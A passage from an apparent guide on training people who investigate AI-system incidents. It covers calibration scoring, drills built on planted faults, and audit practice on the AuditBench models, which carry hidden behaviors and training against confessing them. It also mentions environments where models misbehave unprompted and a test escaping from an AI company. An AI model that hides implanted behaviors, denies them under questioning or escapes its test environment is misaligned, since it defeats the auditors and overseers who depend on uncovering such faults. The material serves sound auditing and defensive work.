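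One drill can't show whether a player is calibrated, since anyone can be unlucky once. Small questions, such as "Will the fault return in the next replay?", give results faster. A yes-or-no question can be scored by squaring the error on "yes" alone, so lower scores are better. Suppose a player answers "yes" to 20 questions with 90% confidence and is right 12 times. Her average score is (12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.33. If she had said 60% each time, it would have been 0.24. Overconfidence added 0.09 to her score, the square of the gap between 90% and 60%.

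Checklists can make this problem worse. In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, students with the incomplete list were no more accurate than students without a list, but they rated their confidence higher, at an average of 68 out of 100 compared with 59. The scale wasn't strictly a probability, but working through a long list may similarly make a responder feel thorough.

### Practice on planted faults

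Scoring a drill requires knowing the correct diagnosis, and the easiest way to know it is to plant the fault. The shop's engineers could set up an isolated copy of the stock tool that reports zero, then ask a colleague to diagnose the agent from real traces instead of a game master's descriptions.

Faults inside a model are harder to plant, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released the AuditBench models, whose hidden behaviors are known. A trainee can question one of the models to find its hidden behavior, then check her answer. She should practice on several kinds, because the method used to implant a behavior affects how hard it is to find. The best tool in their tests succeeded in 87% of attempts on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing it. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from sample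 conversations and had the stronger training. A trainee who practiced only on the easier models could come to trust a technique that fails on the others.

*Model Incrimination* offers six environments as "practice grounds". The misbehavior in them arises without anyone implanting it, which makes them more realistic than exercises with implanted misbehavior. But nobody knows the model's true motive, so a trainer can't mark a diagnosis as right or wrong. The trainer can instead ask a trainee to predict how often the model will misbehave after a particular change, then run the test and score the prediction.

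A misbehaving model used in a drill can cause real harm if it escapes the practice environment. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testing controls with an AI attacker only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, and drills need the same precaution.

The greater danger is that people plant only the faults they can imagine. A team with Hugging Face's blind spot in July would never have written a drill about a test escaping from an AI company. Its drill scores would also overstate how well it handles real incidents. If responders solve 90% of planted faults but only 30% of unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of real incidents are unfamiliar, they will solve 78% of real incidents.

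Several habits reduce the problem. Someone outside the team can write some of the drills. Some drills should have two causes, some should have a cause that isn't on the team's list, and some should have no fault at all. Trainers can also damage a copy of the system without planning the outcome, as Google's Search team does. Real incidents are the best source of drills because no trainer had to think of their causes. After each incident, the team should save the traces, remove customers' names, and write down which clues misled people before they forget.
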